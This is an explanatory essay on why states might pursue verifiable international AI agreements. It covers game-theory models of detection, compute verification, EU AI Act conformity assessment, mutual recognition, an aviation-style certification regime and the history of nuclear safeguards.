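# Why states might seek verifiable international agreements on AI: trade, peace and shared risks

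## Three motives for AI agreements, and what verification adds

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement between two or more states on how they will build, use, sell or share AI systems. It may be a treaty between two rivals or a set of rules open to every country. Verification is any process that lets the parties judge whether the others are complying. Some methods, such as satellite photography and spying, can be used without the other side's help, while others require its cooperation, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

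Some agreements work well enough on promises alone, but others are never made because nobody can check compliance. A state that limits its AI programme while a rival secretly continues its own may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. How much checking an AI agreement needs depends a good deal on why states want it.

### Prosperity, peace and safety

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons states might want verifiable agreements on AI: to create economic opportunities, to preserve peace and to reduce other risks. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) shortens the list to prosperity, peace and safety.

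The economic motive is cross-border trade. Harack and colleagues think trade in AI goods and services might stay sharply limited unless countries harmonise their product and safety rules, either by making them the same or by accepting each other's as equivalent. They point to civil aviation and merchant shipping, where common standards helped worldwide networks to grow. Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI service run by a company in another country, but will send patient records only if it can be sure the company does not keep them. If both governments accept the same proof that the service retains no data, the sale can go ahead. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy, and Harack and colleagues do not estimate how much trade is at stake.

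Peace is the motive with the highest stakes. An AI arms race could use up money that both sides would rather spend on something else, and make each look more threatening to the other. A state that expects to fall behind for good may even consider preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. If two rivals agreed to do no military work in their civilian data centres, each would want evidence that the other was complying, since the same chips can run a translation service and a targeting program on the same day.

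The safety motive concerns accidents, misuse and dangerous capabilities that reach terrorists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a testing rule for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. Developers would have to measure how far a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. If only one country takes this precaution and a developer elsewhere releases a similar model untested, the careful country still faces the same terrorist threat, and perhaps has a weaker industry as well.

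The motives overlap. An AI company has a commercial reason to want its foreign competitors to be careful, because an accident at one company could hurt the others, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hurt the prospects of nuclear power far beyond the plants concerned. But the motives differ in how much harm a hidden breach could do. Courts and customers can mostly repair the damage when a company secretly keeps customer data, whereas a secret military programme might deprive a rival of its security. The more a state stands to lose, the less it can rely on a promise alone. Harack and colleagues note that governments spent decades looking for a way to verify a ban on chemical weapons before they agreed to one, yet accepted a ban on biological weapons without verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

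### An agreement without a police force

States can verify only some joint statements. Harack and colleagues leave out agreements about beliefs and intentions, because no observation could settle whether a government has kept them. They also leave out acts that anyone can see at once, such as a payment into an account. That leaves conduct that produces evidence another state could, at least in theory, find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides agreements about such conduct into rules, an institution that applies the rules and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking or inspections.

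Institutions for enforcing agreements between states are weak. If a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue, and the state will seize the company's assets if it ignores the judgment. No institution has that power over states. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to carry out its rulings. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. An AI agreement between those two countries would therefore last only as long as both preferred keeping it to breaking it.

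Verification can affect that preference. According to Harack and colleagues, states use it to detect violations so that they can respond, to deter violations by making discovery likely, and to let compliant states prove openly and continually that they are complying.

The last of these purposes is easy to overlook. A government that keeps its word gains little if its rival assumes the worst and builds up anyway. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it has no secret programme is harder, because it must account for everything else it might be doing. Harack and colleagues see a partial solution in counting something finite. The obvious candidate is compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to build and run AI, and the calculations done on them. If a state can account for what nearly all of its chips are doing, it has little compute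 left for a hidden project, unless it also makes chips in secret.

### How much detection is enough

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows why two states that would both gain from restraint may fail to achieve it. Suppose two states have agreed to limit some AI activity. In each round, say a year, each state either keeps the limit or secretly cheats. If both keep it, each scores 3. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. If both cheat, each scores 1. When the game is played only once, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both cheat and each scores 1.

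Repetition can change this. Suppose that once a state catches the other cheating, the agreement collapses for good and each side gets 1 a round for ever. Let d be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with this one: at d = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. Cheating for one round gains 5 − 3 = 2. Discovery costs 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round, and that whole stream of losses is worth 2d/(1 − d) today. If p is the chance of detection per round, cheating does not pay as long as p times the loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

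p ≥ (5 − 3)(1 − d) / (d(3 − 1)).

For a patient state, with d = 0.9, the future loss is worth 18, so a 2/18 chance of detection, or about 0.11, is enough. For a state with d = 0.6, the loss is worth 3, so the chance of detection must be about 0.67. If detection is certain, the formula reduces to the textbook condition that d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of games between people and AI players, uses the same condition with other payoffs.

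Harack and colleagues point out that d, the measure of patience, moves toward 1 when the parties interact and can react to each other more often. If the impatient state with d = 0.6 a year faces monthly detection and response, with the payoffs spread evenly over the months, the required chance of detection falls to about 0.04 a month. This amounts to about 0.41 over the year, compared with 0.67 for yearly rounds.

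If undetected cheating yields 30 instead of 5, the gain is 27, while the loss at d = 0.9 is still worth only 18. The required chance of detection is then 1.5, which is impossible. Even certain detection would not deter cheating, because it comes after the cheater has taken the gain. The most advanced AI raises this worry. Harack mentions the possibility that the state controlling it would gain a decisive and permanent military advantage, and a state in that position would have little to fear from the end of an agreement.

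The remedy is to catch the cheater earlier. Suppose winning the prize takes a period of secret work, and discovery during that period cancels the prize and leaves the cheater with 1 a round from the start. At d = 0.9, complying for ever is worth 30. A cheater who isn't caught in time collects 30 and then 1 a round, for a total value of 39, while one who is caught in time gets only 10. Cheating therefore has no advantage over complying once the chance of early detection reaches 9/29, or about 0.31, even though certain detection after the prize was won did not deter it.

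Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reached almost the same figure with a more elaborate model of a pause in frontier AI development. In that model, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to a government, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2, and the race that follows discovery is worth 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to remove the temptation to break out. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the closeness of the two figures is not significant in itself. The model shows that deterrence can work when discovery is far from certain, but at 32 per cent, a state that tried anyway would still succeed about two times in three. That might satisfy a government that trusts its rival to weigh the payoffs, but not one that fears its rival would gamble regardless.

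The time available to detect a violation can also shrink as a pause goes on. In Gan's example, a lagging rival that broke the pause at its start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. A rival that broke it after two years would need less than six months, because both sides' stocks of chips keep growing while their models don't improve.

These calculations all assume that nobody raises a false alarm. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains that cooperation can still survive in theory if signals are noisy. However, the parties will then sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated.

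*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state would cheat only if it believed that the other was cheating. Suppose the payoff for cheating alone in the example falls from 5 to 2, because the cheater may lose control of what it builds. A state that is sure the other will comply now prefers to comply too. If the other payoffs stay the same, it will comply as long as it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Even quite imperfect verification can then give each state enough confidence to comply.

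The disagreement is ultimately about the technology. In Gan's example, a lone breakout carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 per cent and nothing else changed, breaking out would leave a state worse off than cooperating, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Nobody can measure this risk in advance, and governments may well disagree about it. A careful negotiator would plan for the prisoner's dilemma, which is the harder game, because it takes only one party that believes it would gain by breaking out.

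### When proof costs security

Better detection can make an agreement safer, but states hesitate to allow inspections because information that proves compliance can also make them less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this transparency-security tradeoff as bargaining between a state that might arm and a state that wants to monitor it. They argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state can always let the other side inspect. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore works only if the chance of catching a cheat is high enough to keep the inspected state honest, and if what the inspectors learn does not give the other side so large an advantage that it breaks the deal to exploit it.

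The state with d = 0.6 will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 0.67 a round. If satellites and spies alone give a 0.3 chance, and the most intrusive inspections this state can safely bear would raise it to 0.5, no deal is possible, although both sides would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War. By their account, the Iraqi government had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments never got the assurance they wanted, which contributed to the war of 2003.

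According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, whether the method reveals only what the agreement covers, and how much the other side already knows from its own spying. For AI, the severity varies. An inspector who walks through a data centre sees the layout, chips and cables, which are mostly what the inspector came to check. But an army that depends on AI chips will not want an adversary to know where they all are.

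Software may ease the problem because, unlike a human inspector, it can be designed to keep and transmit nothing beyond the answer to an agreed question. With such privacy-preserving computation, one party runs a test on its secret data, and the other sees only the result and proof that the right test ran on the right data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind. Harack thinks their approach could work at scale today, but would not rely on current versions to protect state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China. For now, the technique suits commercial agreements better than military ones.

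### What states can check now, and what they might check later

Harack and colleagues judged several families of agreement twice, once assuming that states implemented them immediately, in 2025, and once assuming five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
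| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The only condition behind the "political limitations" is that the state sending the knowledge or chips must find the risk of misuse tolerable. Agreements that resemble older ones are generally about as easy to verify as those were. For instance, a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to check that nobody is misusing the common funds.

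Much of what states might want for trade, and some of what they might want for safety, is already achievable. Peace between military rivals will probably require what the last two rows of the table describe.

Data centres move from "no" to "yes" because engineers could build the missing equipment. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are calculating. Harack and colleagues propose hardware that produces a cryptographic fingerprint of each computation without revealing its content. Both sides would inspect a neutral data centre, where the fingerprints would later prove that a state had handed over its true records and agreed programs would test those records against the rules. A crash programme for a few key data centres might take about a year, and a more robust system one to three years. These judgments rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including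 that developers can spread a model's training over many small sites with little loss.

Agreements on AI weapons are hard to verify. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary defeat it, so an army has good reason to keep inspectors away. A state can also change the software after the inspectors leave. More engineering would help only a little with either problem.

The "yes" for data centres is the most important entry in the table, but it needs qualifying. Baker and colleagues also think that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but they expect that a determined state could get round the hardware-based methods until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. In April 2026 Harack still put a complete and robust system a few years away. A rule about what happens inside known data centres is also worth much less if a rival can build a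 dangerous model in an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden compute is the first check to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, located those that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but at least hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

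Better verification tools will not produce an agreement that neither side wants. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that in arms control generally, both sides must be open to an agreement, at least in principle, before anyone can design a workable one.

### What enforcement must add

In the numerical example, punishment followed discovery automatically. In real life a government has to choose it, and usually has to pay for it.

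The simplest way to punish a violator is to stop complying too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an AI agreement that relies almost entirely on this threat. Chips would report whether a state is following the rules but would not force it to, and every party would know that a breach could lead the others to abandon the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, is backed by further penalties. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recounts, a violator can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology and face diplomatic isolation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can refer the case to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions. An agreement could also build enforcement into the equipment, for example with chips that run only under a current licence. This prevents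 violations, but it also gives whoever issues the licences a great deal of power, and Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of that power.

Someone must also decide whether a breach has occurred. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run their own verification effort alongside a common technical body that shares everything it learns with both. Neither country would have to rely on an international official's judgment. But the best evidence may come from spies, and a government that publishes it risks exposing its source.

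Even a government with good evidence of a violation may prefer to ignore it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. However good the inspectors are, a rival that expects this has little reason to fear detection.

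Gan's model shows how fear could produce the same weakness. In the model, the compliant state punishes a breakout by restarting its own AI development. This threat is believable in the basic example, because the strategic position the state recovers is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and danger only 0.8. Gan then tried the much grimmer scenario that supplies the model's other numbers, in which a race from the outset carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At those odds, the leading state would rather keep waiting than race. Its rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, so the pause would depend on trust alone for its first half-year.

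## Common rules for AI products sold across borders

A government that restarts an AI race to punish another country for breaking an AI agreement also endangers itself. Threatening to stop buying that country's AI products is safer. How well that threat works depends on how much the seller stands to lose.

### How much trade is at stake

The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees the main global trade agreements. According to its *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 per cent and world output (GDP) by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040. These increases are relative to a world without AI-driven advances (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*).

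The figures come from a model of the world economy that calculates how prices, wages and trade adjust to a change. WTO economists added a new industry, AI services, which trains and runs AI models. They assumed that AI takes over some tasks from workers, which raises productivity, and that it makes trading cheaper, for instance by translating documents and helping firms comply with foreign regulations. About half of the extra trade comes from the lower trading costs. The rest comes from productivity gains, which are largest in industries that trade a lot, and from demand for AI services, which a few regions produce and the others import.

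The results depend heavily on the assumptions. A year earlier, a simpler version of the exercise had projected trade growth of only 14 per cent. The 2025 model uses the median estimate of the economists Aghion and Bunel that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which compounds to about 11 per cent over 15 years. The WTO also reports an estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues of 0.07 points a year, or about 1 per cent over the same period.

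None of the WTO's four scenarios includes common AI rules. In the nearest one, poorly prepared countries close half of their gap in digital infrastructure and related policies, and world trade grows by 35.5 per cent instead of 33.7. The scenario also changes which workers benefit most from AI, so the difference of 1.8 percentage points is not purely an effect of policy. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the simulations, also stresses infrastructure and wide use of AI as the way for poorer countries to gain more.

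Common rules could still matter more than this suggests, because in the model AI services are easy to sell abroad. If national rules kept them out, some of the projected trade would never happen. On the other hand, AI that helps firms cope with foreign regulations makes the differences between those regulations less costly. A WTO working paper of September 2026, *A Quantitative Analysis of Trade Policy Cooperation Scenarios*, varies digital trade policies together with tariffs, uncertainty and other trade costs, so its totals would not isolate the cost of differing AI rules. For chips and other hardware, ordinary tariffs may be the bigger obstacle, as some low-income countries have kept the right to charge up to 45 per cent on goods used for AI.

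Suppose a safety assessment costs €200,000 in each country, and a company expects to earn €1 million in one large country and €150,000 in each of ten small ones. If every country requires its own assessment, the company sells only in the large one. If the small countries accept the large country's certificate, the company earns another €1.5 million without paying for another assessment, and their hospitals or schools get a product they would otherwise lack. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) similarly lists easier access to foreign markets and less duplicated compliance work among the attractions of certification.

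### One product's way into the EU

The European Union (EU) already has harmonised rules for AI across its member countries. Suppose a company in Brazil wants to sell European hospitals software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Because the software is a medical device that already needs an outside check under EU law, the Act classes it as high-risk.

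The company must appoint a representative in the EU and prepare a technical file. The file must explain how the company manages risks, what data it used for training, how doctors can oversee the software, and how accurate and secure it is. The company also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing and testing the product and dealing with faults.

A notified body carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements of the market where it is sold. Notified bodies are testing organisations, often private companies, that EU governments have approved. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the AI check is part of the existing check on medical devices. A body that already assesses these devices can therefore do both if the authorities have confirmed its independence and competence. It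 must also apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body assessing a system can examine the training data, run its own tests and visit the offices where the company develops the software. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. European officials have no general right to enter an office in São Paulo, but the company lets the notified body in because otherwise it can't sell in the EU, and because the body has to protect the company's trade secrets.

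The company would normally consult harmonised standards to learn what the notified body will look for. European standards organisations write these to turn the Act's general requirements into specific technical ones. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a maker who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. But the standards are late, which the EU gave as one reason for amending the Act. The delay also affects makers of some other products, who can normally assess their own products if they follow the harmonised standards for them. When the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

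The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Before the change, all of the Act's rules were due to apply by 2 August 2027. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. So the Brazilian company has until August 2028 to meet the AI requirements, but the older medical device rules already apply to it.

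If the company had made software for sorting job applications, it would have had less time to comply but an easier check. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring, the maker assesses its own system and signs a declaration. The law's checks therefore range from a company's self-assessment to an outside examination of its model.

### Accepting another country's certificate

A Brazilian company selling hospital software in the EU would save time and money if a testing organisation in Brazil could assess it. A mutual recognition agreement, in which countries accept each other's tests or certificates, could allow this. Under a modest agreement, Brazilian testers would apply the EU's rules and the EU would accept their findings. A more ambitious one would treat Brazil's own rules as equivalent, so software approved for Brazilian hospitals could be sold to European ones without another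 assessment.

If governments accept each other's tests of AI products, they need to know that the testers in other countries are strict. A tester in Brazil, for example, may be tempted to go easy on a local company when the patients at risk are in Europe. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, addresses this problem by having its assessment bodies review one another. It also forbids countries to repeat each other's tests, since a government could use duplicate testing to obstruct foreign firms.

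Some of the arrangements countries need to accept one another's AI testing already exist. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows testing organisations in other countries to act as notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their government. Many countries also have a national accreditation body, which checks the competence of testers, and these bodies recognise one another through two international networks, the IAF and ILAC. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of such an arrangement as a sign that a country is ready for cross-border cooperation on AI. Membership shows that others trust a country's accreditors in general, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept an AI certificate.

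Regional trade agreements were the main route for cooperation on AI and trade when the WTO surveyed them in 2025, but few covered AI, and most of those only recognised its potential for growth. Fewer named regulation as an area for joint work, which is still far less than accepting certificates. The need is also less urgent because exporters will not need the EU's high-risk assessments until December 2027 at the earliest.

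Mutual recognition is easier when both countries share a minimum standard. China's civil aviation law, for example, recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum.

### How aviation checks the checkers

That minimum comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses ICAO as one of its main models for AI. ICAO sets safety standards and leaves national authorities to apply them to airlines and airports. It then audits those authorities and publishes how well each country complies. The audits cover both a country's laws and how it applies them, for instance whether the authority licenses operators properly and gets safety problems fixed. *International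 Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the same approach at the International Maritime Organization, which deals with shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which deals with money laundering.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't ground aircraft, so the pressure to meet its standards comes from countries with attractive markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards, and if one does not, the FAA can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. The FAA rates the authority, so even a careful airline can face restrictions if its regulator is weak. When the FAA lowered Mexico's rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

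Countries under pressure to fix problems also get help. Without it, the system would mostly punish countries for being poor. After an ICAO audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

Pressure through market access evidently gets governments to change their rules, but it is less clear whether the new rules make people safer. Trager and colleagues report 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts must account for much of this improvement, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money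 laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but nobody can easily tell whether criminals launder less money.

AI would be harder to regulate internationally than aviation. Officials can inspect or detain a plane when it lands, while a model can cross a border over the internet. Plane crashes are public, but a company may be able to hide the failure of an AI system. The great powers also have similar interests in air safety, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that some might use an AI inspection body to learn about their rivals' best companies.

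### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would do for civilian AI roughly what the International Civil Aviation Organization does for flying. It would set minimum standards, mainly for frontier AI, and certify countries whose laws meet them and whose regulators can enforce them. Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs.

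A standard might, for example, require a country to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Regulators would raise or lower these thresholds as the technology changed. National agencies would supervise the companies, so the details of how an American or Chinese company builds its models would stay with its own government. This would avoid much of the tradeoff between transparency and security, but members would have to trust the organisation's judgment of national regulators without seeing those regulators' evidence.

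The most original part of the proposal is its approach to enforcement. Punishing a violator also hurts the country that does it, so each member would rather leave the job to others. Under the proposal, a country might have to write the import ban into its own law to keep its certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default unless members acted together to prevent it. This partly answers the complaint that governments overlook violations to protect an agreement. However, the organisation would still have to withdraw a certificate first, and its board might hesitate for a long time before doing that to a large country.

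Suppose a country's companies earn 100 a year from AI exports, and meeting the standards would cost 20. If members buy a tenth of those exports, the country loses only 10 by staying out, so it stays out. If they buy half, it would lose 50, so it joins. Non-members then lose access to its market too, so countries still outside have more to lose by staying out. This is why GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests in its summary that a few major players could start the organisation and let it grow.

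The process can also reverse. If a large market leaves, membership is worth less to those who remain, and more of them may leave. A country whose AI companies earn most of their money at home would feel little pressure to join. Some evidence supports the general approach. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may be more willing to attach trade penalties to treaties they already expect to keep.

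### Who would gain and who would be shut out

Countries with leading AI companies would keep their access to foreign markets and get some protection from careless developers abroad. The companies would face fewer conflicting rules, and competitors in countries with lax rules could no longer undercut them. The companies would also be less exposed to a public backlash like the one nuclear accidents brought on the whole nuclear industry. Two of the twelve people who wrote the proposal worked for Microsoft, though they were not speaking for it.

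Poorer countries have more to lose, because many have only recently begun to regulate AI. Such a country could fail its audit for lack of trained staff, even if it had no dangerous AI. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies for governments that ask it to. This would spare a small country the cost of building its own technical agency, but it would still need courts and officials who could act on what the monitors found.

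The WTO's simulations suggest that most poor countries would lose more from a ban on buying AI than from a ban on selling it. The low-income group gains 7.6 per cent in GDP by 2040 if it fails to catch up, 11 per cent with better digital infrastructure, and 15.3 per cent if it also learns to use AI more productively. Catching up in producing AI services adds almost no further gain, because countries can import them.

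The import ban could still affect them indirectly, since it covers goods made with the help of uncertified AI. A clothing factory that plans its production with a model from an uncertified country could lose its customers in member countries, even if the clothes are safe. A narrower ban, covering only AI systems and products in which AI affects safety, would avoid much of this harm while keeping most of the protection.

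### Whether trade law allows it

Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions would be legal. Under WTO agreements, a government may restrict trade when this is necessary to protect life or health, as long as it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse to protect its own industry. To decide what is necessary, WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass, provided they reduce the risks.

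They are defending their own proposal, and the question of less restrictive measures is harder than they suggest. Certifying countries rather than companies shuts out careful companies based in careless countries. The United States ran into this problem in the 1990s, when it banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it kept out even shrimp that boats from uncertified countries had caught by turtle-safe methods. In 2001, after the United States had agreed to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness and had tried seriously to negotiate a treaty, the Appellate Body let the revised ban stand. An AI ban might need a similar exception for companies that can prove their own products safe. That would be fairer, but it would reduce some of the pressure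 on their governments.

Trade law favours national rules that follow international standards, but a standards body counts as international only if it is open to all WTO members. A small founding club could therefore start alone, but it would have to let other WTO members join.

Governments could instead invoke national security, where trade law gives them wide discretion. Other governments could use the same exception to keep out certified products. A legal defeat would also matter less than it once did, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

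### American resistance

The United States has objected to foreign rules for its technology companies. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on these companies. Later that month President Trump signed a memorandum in which he threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and policies that burden American firms.

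The companies have often been more flexible. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy rules rather than lose European customers. The certification proposal might suit the US government better than the AI Act. Under the amended Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. Under the proposal, an American agency would supervise American developers, and foreigners would assess only the agency. The United States already accepts this arrangement in aviation.

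Still, the American government would have to create a regulator that could pass an international audit, and accept the consequences if it failed. If the United States refused, members would have to ban American AI or drop their own rule. Few would cut their hospitals, banks and software companies off from some of the best systems in the world. A certification scheme with an import ban therefore needs the United States to join from the start, or an exemption for it that would be hard to justify to other countries. Mutual recognition can begin without the United States; Brazil and the EU, for example, could already agree on medical software if they trusted each other's testers.

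### The value of different rules

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. When countries try different ones, they can copy what succeeds, and a mistake affects only one market. The EU needed a new law to postpone its high-risk requirements when the standards weren't ready. If those requirements had been part of a worldwide agreement, every member might have had to approve the delay.

Trager and colleagues propose minimum standards for shared dangers, such as threats to public safety, and would leave matters like privacy to each country. They worry about a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to give their own companies an advantage. But they also note that the EU's privacy law moved company policies or government rules in at least 120 countries towards its stricter standard.

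The two accounts fit different kinds of rule. A company can't escape a rule about what it sells in Europe by moving its laboratory abroad, so a large market can set a high standard by itself. A rule about how developers build AI, such as how well they guard a dangerous model against theft, is easier to escape by moving. A model stolen from a badly guarded laboratory can do harm in countries where the company never sold anything. The argument for a common minimum is therefore much stronger for the development of frontier AI than for stroke software or hiring tools.

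### How much verification trade needs

Most trade rules work without foreign inspectors. An importing country can test a product itself, order the seller to withdraw it and fine the local importer, while unhappy customers can sue or switch to another seller. Some schemes rely on buyers alone. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council can sell for a higher price because customers trust that loggers harvested it sustainably.

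These methods work less well when buyers can't learn what they need to know by examining the product, such as whether the company has kept a hospital's patient records. An outside assessor or a privacy-preserving check can provide that information, and the company has a commercial reason to allow it. Tracing every good made with AI would be much harder. The Forest Stewardship Council traces wood by certifying each company that handles it on its way to the shop, but nothing in a shirt shows which AI model planned the shifts at the factory that made it.

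A state that wants only trade can usually rely on audits of other countries' regulators and testers, and on assessments that companies accept in order to reach customers. It has little reason to ask for access to another state's secrets, and product rules would rarely grant that access. The AI Act does not apply to systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across the countries it covered. Governments often don't publish the rules for those uses, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether any exist. Even a perfect certificate for the stroke software would not show whether the buyer's army was running something else on the same chips.

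## Nuclear trade under inspection

Governments had to deal with equipment that has both civilian and military uses long before AI chips existed. A nuclear reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it enough for a bomb. From the 1950s, countries with this technology sold it anyway, but they increasingly insisted on checking how buyers used it.

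### What suppliers and buyers wanted

On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to which the United States and the Soviet Union would contribute uranium from their stocks. The agency would distribute it for peaceful uses, and both countries would have less left for bombs. Little came of this, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg.

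The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to apply safeguards, the inspections and accounting that show that nobody is using a traded technology for weapons. At first, safeguards covered only projects that the agency had helped or that the countries involved had asked it to inspect. Joining the agency did not in itself require a country to let inspectors in.

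The United States wanted customers and allies. Senator John Pastore warned that the country would lose the battle with the Soviet Union if the Soviets were first to bring atomic power to Asia. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear agreements with 42 countries, and by 1968 the Soviet Union had 26. American officials knew that these sales could also spread the means of making bombs. One of them, John Hall, considered in 1956 whether the country should give up the policy and concluded that it should not, because suppliers less worried about weapons would take over the market.

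The Soviet Union at first rejected Eisenhower's plan. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that it would spread weapon-grade material around the world, and the best American reply was that "ways could be found" to stop this. After joining the talks in 1955, the Soviet government still sold reactors without inspections, but buyers had to promise peaceful use and send back the used fuel, which contains plutonium.

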